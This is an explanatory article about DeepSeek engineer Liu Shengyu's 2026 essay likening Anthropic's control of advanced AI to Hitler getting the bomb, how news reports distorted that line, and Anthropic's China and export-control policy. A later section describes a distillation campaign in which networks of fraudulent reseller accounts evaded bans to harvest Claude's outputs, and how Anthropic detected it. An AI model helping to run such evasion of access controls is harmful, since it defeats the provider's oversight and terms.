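# A DeepSeek developer's comparison of Anthropic to Hitler with the atomic bomb (September 2026)

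## The developer, the two companies and the essay

Shortly after midnight on 14 September 2026, Liu Shengyu (刘胜与), an engineer at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, published a personal essay, "I have no choice but to bury my talent in yesterday" (我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天), on the messaging platform WeChat. Most of it was about his trade, which he expected AI to take over. In one sentence near the end, he likened the seriousness of the American company Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to that of Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. News outlets abroad repeated the comparison within days. 龙 reprinted the whole text, with a time stamp of 00:26, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *DeepSeek核心工程师长文刷屏：《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》*. Some English accounts date the essay to 13 September because it was still that day in the United States.

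### Liu Shengyu and his kernel

Liu, whose name appears as 류성위 in Korean reports, entered Peking University in 2021 and studied in its Turing Class, a selective computer science programme. He captained the university's supercomputing team and competed for it at SC23, a large supercomputing conference held in 2023, according to the team's profile page, PKUSC's *Liu Shengyu*. As an undergraduate he also worked on DistServe, a system that runs language models more efficiently by separating the work of reading a prompt from that of writing the answer.

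He declined offers of doctoral places from Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. 郑 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek的“算子仙人”决定和自己的手艺说再见*, a profile on a Hangzhou news site, that he listed six reasons on his blog, with money first, because Berkeley would have paid him a little over $3,000 a month after tax and a safe bedroom in the area cost at least half of that. He joined DeepSeek in April 2025. He was 23 at the time of the essay, and his colleagues nicknamed him 算子仙人, roughly "the kernel immortal".

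A kernel (算子) is a small, heavily optimised program that carries out one step of a model's computation on a chip. The researchers who design a language model decide what it must calculate, which is mostly the multiplication of very large tables of numbers (matrices), but not how the chip does it. A graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs these models, has thousands of arithmetic units, a little very fast memory beside them and much more slow memory further away. Whoever writes the kernel decides how to cut the tables into blocks, when to fetch each block, and how to keep the arithmetic units from idling while they wait for data. Two kernels can produce the same answer at very different speeds. For a single matrix multiplication, cutting up the blocks or ordering the memory reads differently can change performance several times over, according to DoNews' profile of Liu, *“我希望革我自己命的人是我自己”，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧*.

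Liu's kernel handles attention, the step in which a model weighs the earlier parts of a text against each other to predict what comes next. In its plain form, attention compares every token (a word or a piece of one) with every token before it, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report on its previous generation of models, identifies attention as the main computing bottleneck for extremely long texts. The best-known efficient attention kernel is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022. It works through the calculation tile by tile, so that traffic to the slow memory grows only in proportion to the text's length. *AutoKernel* (2026) reports that this makes attention two to four times as fast.

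In the essay Liu takes pride in having written the main attention kernel of DeepSeek V4.1, then a few days old, but he narrows the claim in a footnote. In V4.1, a component called the indexer picks out the tokens that matter most from what the model has read, and the attention kernel works only on those. Liu wrote the kernel, which uses "multi-query attention with a head dimension of 512", meaning that the model represents each token by a list of 512 numbers which many parallel calculations share. He writes that other very strong colleagues and their AI agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) made the indexer.

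박 (2026), in *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"*, was therefore fair to describe him to Korean readers as a "core developer". His kernel was one of many. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the new model's technical report, lists 15 kernels that one common type of layer runs while reading a prompt and 11 that it runs while writing. But his runs in the step that most affects how long a user waits for an answer. 四月 (2026), in *刚写完V4.1主算子就要“转业”？*, also credits him with earlier work on DeepGEMM, DeepSeek's library for matrix multiplication, in February 2025, when he was still a student, and on a rebuilt library for moving data between chips in April 2026.

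Some outlets gave him a more senior title. A headline on the Chinese portal Phoenix, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek算子负责人：《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》* (2026), called him head of kernels, a title he does not give himself anywhere in the essay. Nothing in his record indicates that he is an executive. On the evening of 15 September he posted a follow-up note to explain what he had meant. *DeepSeek 刘胜与 《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》文章引热议* (杨, 2026) reports that in the note he described the views as his own and not those of any company he worked for.

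### DeepSeek and Anthropic

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, in eastern China, and grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) describes how the fund set up an independent organisation to build large models, named it DeepSeek in May 2023 and gave it the aim of reaching human-level AI. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, rarely appears in public. *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* (Thorbecke, 2025) notes that the company publishes no manifestos and had skipped nearly every major technology conference that year. Thorbecke wrote the article because Chen Deli, a senior member of staff, had just broken the company's silence to warn of AI's dangers to society. Because DeepSeek says so little in public, a long and candid essay by an insider was likely to draw attention whatever it contained.

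V4.1 Flash, the model Liu had helped to build, came out on 10 September 2026. DeepSeek (2026) introduced it as the smallest member of a new family, with a larger V4.1 Pro to follow. It has 552 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training that store what a model has learned, but its price is low because it uses only 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) gives an off-peak price of 60 cents per million output tokens. DeepSeek's engineers rated the model level with the leading closed models on most tests but said it trailed them on expert scientific tasks. The early outside evidence available to Franzen suggested good value for money more than a clear lead in ability.

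V4.1 Flash is an open-weight model. DeepSeek has put its weights, the trained parameters, on the public repository Hugging Face under the MIT licence, so anyone may download, run, alter and build a business on them without asking permission. DeepSeek cannot recall the release or see what people do with their copies. DeepSeek and Liu both use the Chinese word for "open source" (开源), a term that in ordinary software implies a fuller release, with everything needed to rebuild the program. The download is free, but running a model of this size takes a rack of expensive chips, and for large installations DeepSeek invited enquiries from organisations with about 2,000 of them. Most people will therefore use even an open-weight model through a paid service, but they will have a choice of services because any firm with the hardware can offer one.

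Anthropic, based in San Francisco, by contrast keeps the weights of its Claude models private, and customers use the models through services run by Anthropic or its commercial partners. The company can therefore set the price, watch for misuse, turn customers away and withdraw a model. Much of the disagreement between Anthropic and its Chinese critics is over whether that control is a safeguard or a danger. The views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on China and the pace of AI development were already well known and widely disliked among Chinese engineers.

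### What the essay is about

The essay is about three thousand Chinese characters long, divided under four headings, and mentions Anthropic only under the last. Liu begins with how quickly AI has advanced. The first ChatGPT could process only a few thousand tokens at a time. Models that reason through a problem before answering followed about two years later, and agents that carry out complex tasks with software tools came a year and a half after that.

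In his own work, he wrote, AI a year earlier could look up documentation, read code and find bugs. Now it could read the low-level languages in which engineers program Nvidia's chips, measure how long each instruction stalled, and optimise a kernel without help. He did not think it could yet plan a kernel's whole design by itself, but he expected it to do so soon. In another six months or a year, he thought, AI would probably write kernels as well as he did, or better. He added that it could already produce a file of code in twenty seconds, which he could not do.

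Two papers bear on that forecast. A month before the essay, *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) described an AI-generated kernel, for a different step of the computation, that ran 1.71 times as fast as the baseline in a contest at a machine-learning conference. In November, *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) reported a test much closer to Liu's speciality. An agent wrote FlashAttention kernels for two generations of Nvidia chips from scratch, without the libraries that human authors rely on, and on average both ran faster than the published versions. The agent's kernel for the older chips was slightly slower, at 0.94 times the published speed, at a head dimension of 256, where each token takes up more of the scarce fast memory. Liu's own kernel works at 512. He also wrote in the follow-up note that he used to beat FlashAttention by hand, so an agent that beats it has not necessarily caught up with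 him. Still, two months into a forecast of six to twelve, agents had passed the public standard he used to measure himself against.

The developer says he keeps improving kernels partly because he enjoys it, even though each improvement speeds up the models that will replace him. A performance gain excites him the way breaking a record excites a video game speedrunner. He adds that other companies would carry on even if he stopped.

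Liu spends the longest part of the essay on what will become of him. He expects to have to change trades (转业), not to lose his job (失业). Until recently, what he enjoyed, what he was good at and what the industry needed were roughly the same thing. Now the industry wants people who can use AI to produce good kernels faster. He would have to become what he calls a "mecha pilot" (机甲驾驶员), directing AI agents the way a pilot in Japanese animation steers a giant fighting robot from inside. He thinks he will do it well and may even come to love it, but that his quiet afternoons at his desk writing a kernel line by line may have ended that summer.

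To explain the loss to outsiders, he tells a parable. In it, you are a master knitter, and rich people come from all the villages around to buy your sweaters. You earn well, and you love sitting at your work by the window with a pot of tea, looking out at the hills and cattle. Then somebody invents a machine that needs only wool and a pattern, and makes sweaters as good as yours much faster. Your competitors can now easily match your old standard, so you have to use the machine too. After twenty years at the craft, you still get more out of it than they do and your living is safe, but the noise of the machine has crushed your pleasure in the work.

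Liu admits to being sentimental and says he once wept on moving out of a flat he had rented for a year. In the follow-up note, he insisted that the whole purpose of the essay was to say goodbye to hand-written kernels, a craft he was helping to automate. He imagined that programming by hand might survive as a sport, as javelin throwing has outlived hunting with spears. In a passage of the note that DoNews quotes, he called himself optimistic about what AI would be able to do and fairly optimistic about his own place in the future. He was pessimistic about whether people would still settle down and do one thing seriously. Some Chinese commentators read the essay as despair about jobs, which is not quite what he wrote.

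A shorter part of the essay is about everyone else. Liu asks whether most students will put eight hours of hard work into a programming assignment when AI can do it in a few minutes for a few cents. He fears that they will never learn to organise a large system, and that a poor engineer with AI will produce bad code several times faster than before. He is unsure whether those skills will still matter or will fade, as fluency in older machine languages did. His last worry, which gets a single line, is whether power will come to count for more than skill or intelligence.

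That question leads into the closing part, where he sketches two possible societies, one of shared abundance and one in which a few technology companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority. He turns to Anthropic only here, in two paragraphs that make up less than a tenth of the essay. In them he makes the comparison and gives his reason for staying at DeepSeek, which is that it builds "powerful, fast, universally accessible AI" (translated in Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). The phrase resembles the Chinese headline DeepSeek had used four days earlier to announce V4.1 Flash, 更强、更快、更普惠, "stronger, faster, more accessible to all".

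## What Liu wrote and how reports changed it

### The sentence

The comparison comes in the essay's penultimate paragraph, just after Liu asks readers to suppose that Anthropic controlled the world's most advanced AI forever and to guess whether society would then turn out "communist or 2077". "Go on, guess," he adds, in Zhang's translation. "Communist" is his word for a society of shared abundance, while "2077" refers to *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game in which giant corporations run the city and most people live badly.

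His own answer is that the most advanced AI should reach everyone openly and cheaply, and he trusts neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to supply it that way. He especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI or AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially any intellectual task a person can). In the next sentence, which made news, he begins "To put it dramatically" and rates the severity of that outcome as "no less than" that of "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies".

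Zhang published this translation in the newsletter ChinaTalk on 18 September. Readers can check it against versions in two other languages. 박 had published the passage in Korean on the news site iNews24 two days earlier. RT (2026), the Russian state broadcaster, summarised it in Spanish from a report in the South China Morning Post, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong.

| Part of the sentence | Zhang (English) | 박 (Korean) | RT (Spanish) |
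|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | "To put it dramatically" | "to exaggerate a little" | Liu grants that the analogy is extreme |
| What Anthropic would control | the most advanced AI or AGI | the most advanced AI or AGI | AGI |
| Measure | severity, "no less than" | severity, about the same | severity, "no less" |
| What Hitler would get | the atomic bomb | atomic bomb technology | nuclear technology |
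| Timing | before the Allies | before the Allies | before the Allies |

All three versions contain a hedge, so Liu almost certainly wrote one. He warns that he is about to sound extreme, but he does not withdraw the claim. If "no less than" is right, he sets Hitler's bomb as the minimum for the comparison. The Korean version is milder on this point. Zhang may also have shortened "atomic bomb technology" to "the atomic bomb", and only her version has "letting", which hints that somebody could have stepped in.

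Liu describes a grave situation that he does not want to come about, and how remote he thinks it is depends partly on what he means by one verb. IT Home (IT之家), a Chinese technology news site whose summary of 16 September stays close to his wording, reports that he does not want Anthropic to 掌握 the most advanced AI. The verb means to have something in one's grasp, and Chinese speakers use it for both mastering a skill and holding power. It does not imply that nobody else has the thing. Taken alone, the line could apply to any month in which Anthropic had the best model. But DoNews reports that the riddle one paragraph earlier uses the same verb with 永远 ("forever"), and in the society Liu fears, almost everyone else has only weak AI, so the better reading is that he means lasting control that shuts others out.

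The last few words describe a race. Both sides in the Second World War worked on nuclear weapons, and Liu's fear is about which side finishes first. He does not say who the Allies are in his version, but his next sentence suggests an answer. He says this is why he chose DeepSeek and has stayed there, since its open models might pull the world back a little from the 2077 end.

Liu is comparing how bad two events would be, not saying that Anthropic is Hitler. The Russian trade site SecurityLab (2026) made this distinction explicitly in *Гитлер с атомной бомбой* ("Hitler with an atomic bomb"), telling readers that Liu had not claimed Anthropic acts like the Nazi regime. But Hitler with an atomic bomb is a frightening thought because of what Hitler wanted, and Liu could have picked an earthquake if he had only scale in mind. His wording doesn't attribute Hitler's aims to Anthropic, but it does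 present Anthropic as a company to fear, so readers had reason to hear an insult.

### The date

郑 writes that the essay was spreading in the early hours of Monday 14 September, and RT reports that Liu posted it that Monday. The time stamp on the Wallstreetcn reprint agrees with this. Zhang gives the date as 13 September, which the time difference with the United States would explain.

The technology desk of Phoenix, a Chinese outlet, wrote late in the afternoon of 15 September that the essay had started to circulate in the small hours of "last night". Taken literally, that means the 15th, but all the other evidence points to the 14th in China. Phoenix was probably using the phrase loosely or had drafted the line a day earlier. On either date, the essay came after 12 September, when Amodei published his call for the leading AI companies to slow down.

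### How the comparison travelled abroad

Within two days the essay had passed 100,000 views on WeChat. It also reached the top of the trending list on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and users of X translated it into several languages, according to 郑. The first Korean reports appeared on 16 September, several of them drawing on Hong Kong newspapers. Most of the distortions of Liu's sentence were in headlines and opening lines.

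The largest change was in a headline on the site of Newspim, a Korean news agency. 최 (2026), in *"앤스로픽, 핵무기 가진 히틀러" 中 딥시크 개발자 경고*, credits the Hong Kong daily Ming Pao. The headline means "'Anthropic, Hitler with nuclear weapons,' Chinese DeepSeek developer warns". It turns Liu's comparison between two events into a description of Anthropic, drops his hedge and the race with the Allies, and implies that Anthropic already has the weapon. The quotation marks attribute the phrase to Liu, although it matches none of the translations of his essay. It could have originated at Ming Pao or at Newspim. The article itself opens far more calmly, with Liu's worry that a few big technology companies will monopolise resources and his case for open AI.

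Two Korean articles omitted Liu's hedge, "to exaggerate a little", one from its headline and the other from the quotation itself. 박's report appeared at 15:53 on 16 September. Eleven minutes later the business daily Financial News published 이 (2026), *"앤트로픽의 AI 장악은 히틀러의 원자탄 선점"이라고 직격탄 날린 중국 CEO*. The two share long stretches of wording, including a parenthesis explaining AGI, so both reporters probably worked from one translation. 박's article includes the hedge in the body but not in the headline, where most people would have seen the comparison. 이's article quotes the same sentence without the hedge and doesn't mark the omission, so readers can't tell that anything is missing.

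Both Korean versions also make a smaller change. In Zhang's translation, Liu first says he does not want Anthropic to control such AI, then makes the comparison in a new sentence. The Korean texts combine the two statements into one conditional sentence: if Anthropic takes control, the severity is that of Hitler getting the bomb. This omits Liu's wish and the brief pause in which he signals that he is about to use a dramatic image.

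One verb also made the Korean reports sound harsher. They translate 掌握 as 장악, which is the same two Chinese characters read in Korean, but the Korean word leans towards seizing or dominating, as when an army takes control of a city. 장 (2026), in *中 딥시크 개발자 "앤트로픽 AI 독점, 나치 핵무기 선점과 같아"*, on ZDNet Korea, used the even stronger 독점, "monopoly". The headline quotes the developer as saying that an Anthropic AI monopoly is the same as the Nazis getting nuclear weapons first. This misquotes Liu, although "monopoly" is a defensible reading of what he feared, given the "forever" in his riddle. "The same as" also claims more than a comparison of severity. Further down, 장 accurately reports that Liu did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI or AGI.

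장 took the story from the South China Morning Post, as RT did. The link in RT's article preserves the newspaper's headline, in which a DeepSeek engineer "slams" Anthropic and OpenAI over their "pacing calls" and "invokes" Nazi Germany. "Invokes" is a careful choice because it doesn't imply that Liu equated anyone with the Nazis. The claim that he criticized the companies over pacing is more open to question. Pacing is Amodei's word for a joint limit on how fast the most advanced AI gains ability, and neither of the two paragraphs in which Liu discusses Anthropic mentions it. There he complains that Anthropic and OpenAI will not make AI open and cheap. The timing made it natural to read the essay as a reply to Amodei, and SecurityLab later presented Liu as an opponent of the slowdown.

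Some reports also changed whom Liu was attacking. 송 (2026) opened *딥시크 V4.1 개발자 류성위, 앤트로픽 AGI 독점을 히틀러 원자탄 선점에 비유*, an article on the Korean site Wikitree, by saying that Liu had aimed the Hitler comparison at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Liu distrusts both companies but reserves the comparison for Anthropic, as 송's later paragraphs make clear. A line in quotation marks under the article's headline has Liu afraid of Anthropic having the most advanced AI, but he wrote that he did not want it. 박 wrote that Liu expected a dystopia if a few technology companies "such as DeepSeek" controlled AI's resources. That reverses the essay, in which DeepSeek is supposed to help prevent such an outcome. It looks like a slip made while summarising, because the claim does not appear in 박's direct quotations.

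Errors about the speaker probably misled readers more. 이's headline calls Liu a Chinese CEO, but the line below it and the article itself call him a developer. SecurityLab's headline attributes the description to DeepSeek in general, though its text explains that Liu was giving a personal opinion, not an official statement. Liu was an engineer writing on his own behalf, but a reader who saw only these headlines would have thought that DeepSeek itself had attacked Anthropic.

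RT's account of the comparison was among the more accurate, keeping both Liu's hedge and the race with the Allies, but its report was still slanted. RT headlined it as a warning about an AI monopoly in the United States and wrote in the first sentence that Liu had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of trying to monopolise advanced AI. In the essay, he makes the weaker charge that he does not trust them to share it.

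### How Chinese outlets handled it

Chinese reports often distorted the essay in the opposite direction, by leaving out the Hitler comparison. IT Home reported that Liu distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI and particularly does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, then went straight to his explanation that "this is also why" he chose DeepSeek. In the essay, the Hitler sentence comes between these two statements. IT Home omitted it without an ellipsis, and the sentences on either side join smoothly, so readers of the summary cannot tell that anything is missing. The omission spread with IT Home's text. A brief by 杨, which appeared on DoNews 35 minutes after the portal Eastmoney carried IT Home's summary, has nearly the same wording and the same gap.

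Neither outlet gave a reason. Liu broke off his description of communism to say he was worried about getting it past the censors. But the comparison with Hitler was still on his WeChat page on 18 September, according to Zhang, so the platform had not censored it by then. The editors may have found it distasteful, or irrelevant to a story about AI and jobs.

DoNews' long profile also leaves out Hitler, and it makes Liu sound more certain than he was. Liu invites readers to guess what permanent control by Anthropic would lead to, but the profile has him say that society would "inevitably" (必然) develop like the game. He clearly expects readers to guess 2077, so the profile gets his opinion right, but it presents a taunt as a forecast. The profile also says he fiercely attacked the American "consensus on slowing down". His essay does say that other companies would carry on if he stopped, but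 he is talking about his own job there.

Other Chinese coverage differed over how much Anthropic mattered to the story. Yicai Global's *Key DeepSeek Engineer Sees AI Surpassing His Coding Skills Within a Year* (2026) led with Liu's forecast about his own work. The news and commentary site Guancha asked in a headline whether the essay was a counterattack on Anthropic. Its article, carried by the large Chinese portal 网易 as *DeepSeek算子负责人长文引爆网络，《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》是在反击Anthropic吗* (2026), says that the essay's main subject is the predicament of a top developer. It also devotes a section to a complaint Liu did not make, about Anthropic keeping customers' prompts and answers for 30 days, and for up to two years after a safety alert. The article says that big American companies' unease about this "resonates" with Liu's warning, though his warning was about who would have access to the best AI.

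Chinese readers of the IT Home summary would therefore have seen a craftsman's farewell with some criticism of Anthropic near the end, while Korean readers of Newspim's headline would have seen that Liu called an American company Hitler.

### The follow-up note

The Chinese technology news service TMTPost (钛媒体) had published a report on Liu's follow-up note by 23:05 on Tuesday 15 September. According to its headline, *DeepSeek工程师刘胜与：会继续坚持写算子以及不断引入AI Agent写算子*, he will go on writing kernels and keep bringing in AI agents to write them. Liu explained in the note that the point of his essay was the farewell to hand-written kernels. He had not meant to express anxiety about unemployment, and still less (更不是) to stress how open and accessible DeepSeek is and how unlikeable (不讨喜) Anthropic is.

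不讨喜 means something like "hard to like". The phrase is much milder than the language of the essay, but in using it Liu still took for granted that Anthropic is hard to like. He kept his opinion of the company and corrected only the weight that readers had put on one paragraph. He had reason to correct it, since little of the essay is about Anthropic.

Liu added a disclaimer, but the Chinese reports disagree about what it covered. According to IT Home, he wrote that the penultimate paragraph was his personal view and did not represent the position of any company he worked for. 杨 applies the disclaimer to the whole essay. 杨's text otherwise follows IT Home's closely, so the words "penultimate paragraph" were most likely lost in shortening. The narrower version also makes more sense, because the penultimate paragraph contains the comparison that had caused the trouble, and readers are more likely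 to mistake a judgement on a competitor for company policy than an engineer's sadness about his craft. Read strictly, that version does not cover the riddle in the preceding paragraph.

In the note, Liu denies that the essay was mainly an attack on Anthropic or that it expressed DeepSeek's position, but he does not retract what he wrote in the paragraph. None of the reports describes him apologising, calling the comparison excessive or saying that he had come to trust Anthropic more. His only qualification of the comparison remains the essay's phrase "to put it dramatically".

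In Korean, 박 and 이 reported only part of the note. Both mention that Liu had not set out to discuss how unlikeable Anthropic was and that the views were his own, but neither mentions that he denied the essay was about fear of unemployment and called it a farewell. 이 also includes a passage in which Liu expects AI to keep getting stronger, with physical AI (AI that acts in the physical world, for example through robots) and recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI) still to come. The reports by 송, 장 and RT don't mention that Liu had written again, although 송's went online about an hour after TMTPost's report and the other two came later still.

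## Anthropic's policy toward China and DeepSeek before September 2026

Liu did not explain in his follow-up note why he found Anthropic hard to like. By then Anthropic had spent twenty months publicly arguing that the United States should stop China from catching up in AI. It had also closed its products to Chinese-owned firms and accused DeepSeek of copying from Claude.

Anthropic believes that AI will soon be powerful enough to determine which countries hold power. *2028*, a policy paper it published in May 2026, gives its fullest account of what should follow from that. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and powerful AI could do that work in their place. The same systems could break into an enemy's networks, steer swarms of drones and speed up research on other military technologies. Anthropic expects the political system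 that builds such AI first to shape the rules for its use, and it wants elected governments to have that role instead of the Chinese Communist Party.

Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of chips, and American companies design the best ones. US export controls limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Anthropic believes Chinese developers already have the talent, electricity and data they need, so chips are the one input Washington can still withhold. It also argues, on safety grounds, that if American and Chinese companies were level, each would be afraid to stop and test its models properly, whereas a country with a comfortable lead would have time to do so.

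Most of the serious criticism has been about how withholding chips is supposed to prevent automated repression. Someone can fear such repression and still doubt that this policy will stop it.

### The January 2025 essay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first applied this argument to DeepSeek at the end of January 2025, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model, and Nvidia's share price had fallen by about 17 per cent. Amodei argued that the chip controls had not failed, though many people thought they must have if a Chinese company could do so well so cheaply.

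Amodei gave the example of a discovery that halves the cost of training, so that a test score which used to take $10 million of computing takes $5 million. He wrote that companies in practice still spend the full $10 million or more to get a better model, because a smarter model is worth so much. Each gain in efficiency therefore makes a chip more useful. He guessed that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. V3, the model underneath R1, fit the existing trend, roughly matching American models seven to ten months older at a lower price. He praised its engineering as innovative, and thought it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to reach that point on the trend.

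Amodei expected that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion. Some had probably reached China before a ban and others through smuggling. He reasoned that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. He therefore thought well-enforced controls would determine whether the world became "bipolar", with such AI in both the United States and China, or "unipolar", with it only in the United States and its allies. He added that even a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI.

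Liu would later describe something close to this as a nightmare, but his riddle was about one company holding the best AI forever. Amodei was writing about several American companies and a group of allied countries, and he said it was unclear whether their lead would last. In a footnote he wrote that everyone, including people in China, should share in the benefits for science and medicine, and that the aim was to prevent military dominance. A critical report, 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*, reduced the choice to all-powerful AI in American hands or all-powerful AI in Chinese hands. That leaves out Amodei's qualifications, but it is a fair account of how the essay would look to someone who wanted neither.

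"I don't see DeepSeek themselves as adversaries," Amodei wrote, and he described its staff as smart, curious researchers who wanted to make useful technology. He objected to the government they answered to. This distinction didn't change his recommendation, since a chip ban affects researchers as well as the army.

Amodei repeated it in an interview with Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk in February 2025. Schneider asked what he would say to Chinese students in the West who wondered why they should work for him. Amodei replied that he had nothing against researchers from any country and was worried about a form of government. He wanted the United States to be about two years ahead, the largest lead he thought it could achieve. It might spend about six months of that lead making its own systems safe.

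The interview also contains his best-known criticism of DeepSeek. Anthropic tests whether models will give out information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested", because it had no blocks against producing such material. He gave no scores. He also said he did not think current models were really dangerous in this way, though models might be later that year or the next. As he described it, the model failed because it did not refuse such questions, apparently because DeepSeek had not trained it to, rather than because it knew more biology than its rivals. He advised taking the risk seriously, but said he hoped first that DeepSeek's engineers would come and work in America, for Anthropic or another employer.

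### Closing Claude to Chinese-owned companies

Amodei told ChinaTalk that there was a way to share AI's benefits with China without handing over the technology's military uses. He said an American company could keep the model on its own computers and rent out time on it. A Chinese laboratory could use it to look for a cancer drug, while the company blocked questions about hydrogen bombs or the location of nuclear submarines. He called this a useful form of trade that should happen.

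Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China, and on 4 September 2025 it extended the ban to Chinese-owned companies abroad. Under Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), a company may not use Claude if more than half of it is owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in a region where Anthropic does not sell, regardless of where the company itself is located. A Chinese group could therefore no longer get access by registering a subsidiary in another country. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the firms the change could affect.

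Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rule. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, regardless of what their employees want, so a subsidiary that looks harmless might end up serving the army. Customers might also use Claude's answers to train competing models. Both are real risks, but the rule excludes every company above the ownership threshold, including those that design medicines rather than weapons.

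Anthropic had already decided not to sell Claude in China, where Liu works. That decision matters more to Liu's complaint about access than anything Amodei wrote about geopolitics.

The announcement also referred to "adversarial nations like China", a phrase that contributed to at least one researcher's resignation. Yao Shunyu, a physicist, had joined Anthropic in October 2024 and worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He resigned on 19 September 2025, fifteen days after the announcement, and started at Google DeepMind ten days later. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40 per cent of his decision to strong disagreement with Anthropic's "anti-china statements", and mentioned the recent description of China as an adversarial nation. He said the other 60 per cent mostly involved internal information he could not disclose.

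China was only part of why Yao left, and by his own estimate the smaller part. He thought most people at Anthropic would disagree with the wording, and he still recommended the company as one of the best places for a physicist to start in AI. But Anthropic had chosen the phrase "adversarial nations", which refers to countries, and his account shows that Amodei's distinction between a people and its government had not come across even to a colleague who otherwise liked working there.

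### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, usually to make a smaller, cheaper version of a large one. In early 2025 Amodei declined to say whether DeepSeek had distilled an American competitor's model, but a year later Anthropic accused DeepSeek of doing so.

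Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on use from China. Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 of the exchanges, less than one per cent, to DeepSeek, compared with 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

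Some of the requests attributed to DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces worked examples that teach a model to reason. Others asked Claude to grade answers using a marking scheme. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a scoring system rewards the better attempts, so Claude would in effect have been DeepSeek's scoring system. A third set asked for harmless ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these answers to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

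Anthropic's terms bar Chinese companies from using its services, so they got access through resellers, who spread the traffic over large networks of accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the suspicious requests with ordinary customers' questions. Because any single prompt might look innocent, Anthropic looked for tens of thousands of near-identical prompts on one narrow skill, sent from accounts that shared payment methods and were active at the same hours. To identify the users, it then compared IP addresses and the metadata attached to requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same users on their own systems. Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers.

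That method is plausible, and Anthropic stated high confidence in the result. But the post only describes the evidence, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. TechInformed reports that OpenAI had made a similar accusation in a memo to a US House committee on 12 February, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and of hiding where its requests came from. OpenAI, like Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek and has the same interest in the matter.

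Anthropic connected the accusation to its wider policy. It argued that if Chinese models improve quickly because they learn from American ones, their progress is not evidence that export controls have failed. It also warned that a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can use the copy if its developer releases the weights.

Many critics answered that Anthropic was in no position to complain. It had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports the view that this made it an awkward messenger. The reply is a weak defence of DeepSeek, because one company's use of pirated books does not entitle another to open false accounts. It does more damage to Anthropic's moral case, because Anthropic describes its models as the product of years of research and billions of dollars, and the books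 were also the product of other people's work.

A more careful objection came from the Chinese WeChat account 野生编辑部, in a commentary that the business site Huxiu reprinted on 12 September 2026. It distinguishes three things that Anthropic calls a "distillation attack": breaking a contract on the use of outputs, opening fraudulent accounts, and secretly passing on users' requests. The commentary argues that the dispute would otherwise be a commercial one, and that Anthropic groups the three together so that Congress will outlaw all training on another model's outputs. Anthropic's May 2026 paper gives this some support. It asks for "a legislative clarification that distillation attacks are illegal", which suggests that Anthropic was not sure existing law prohibited them.

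野生编辑部 also criticized the founders of China's AI companies, calling them technically clever but politically stupid for handing Washington such material. It claimed that ByteDance had forbidden distillation because its long fight over TikTok had taught it how a business dispute becomes a national security issue.

### Two scenarios for 2028

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic turned these ideas into a policy programme and described two scenarios for 2028, by which time it expects AI to be transforming economies and armies. In the first, the US government has tightened its controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American companies release in 2028. In the second, the US government has taken no further action, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and cheap Chinese AI is spreading through much of the world, along with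 the Chinese government's influence.

To get the first outcome, Anthropic asked for three things:

- an end to chip smuggling and to Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, with tighter limits on chipmaking equipment
- penalties for distillation, and help for American companies in detecting it
- government support for exporting American AI

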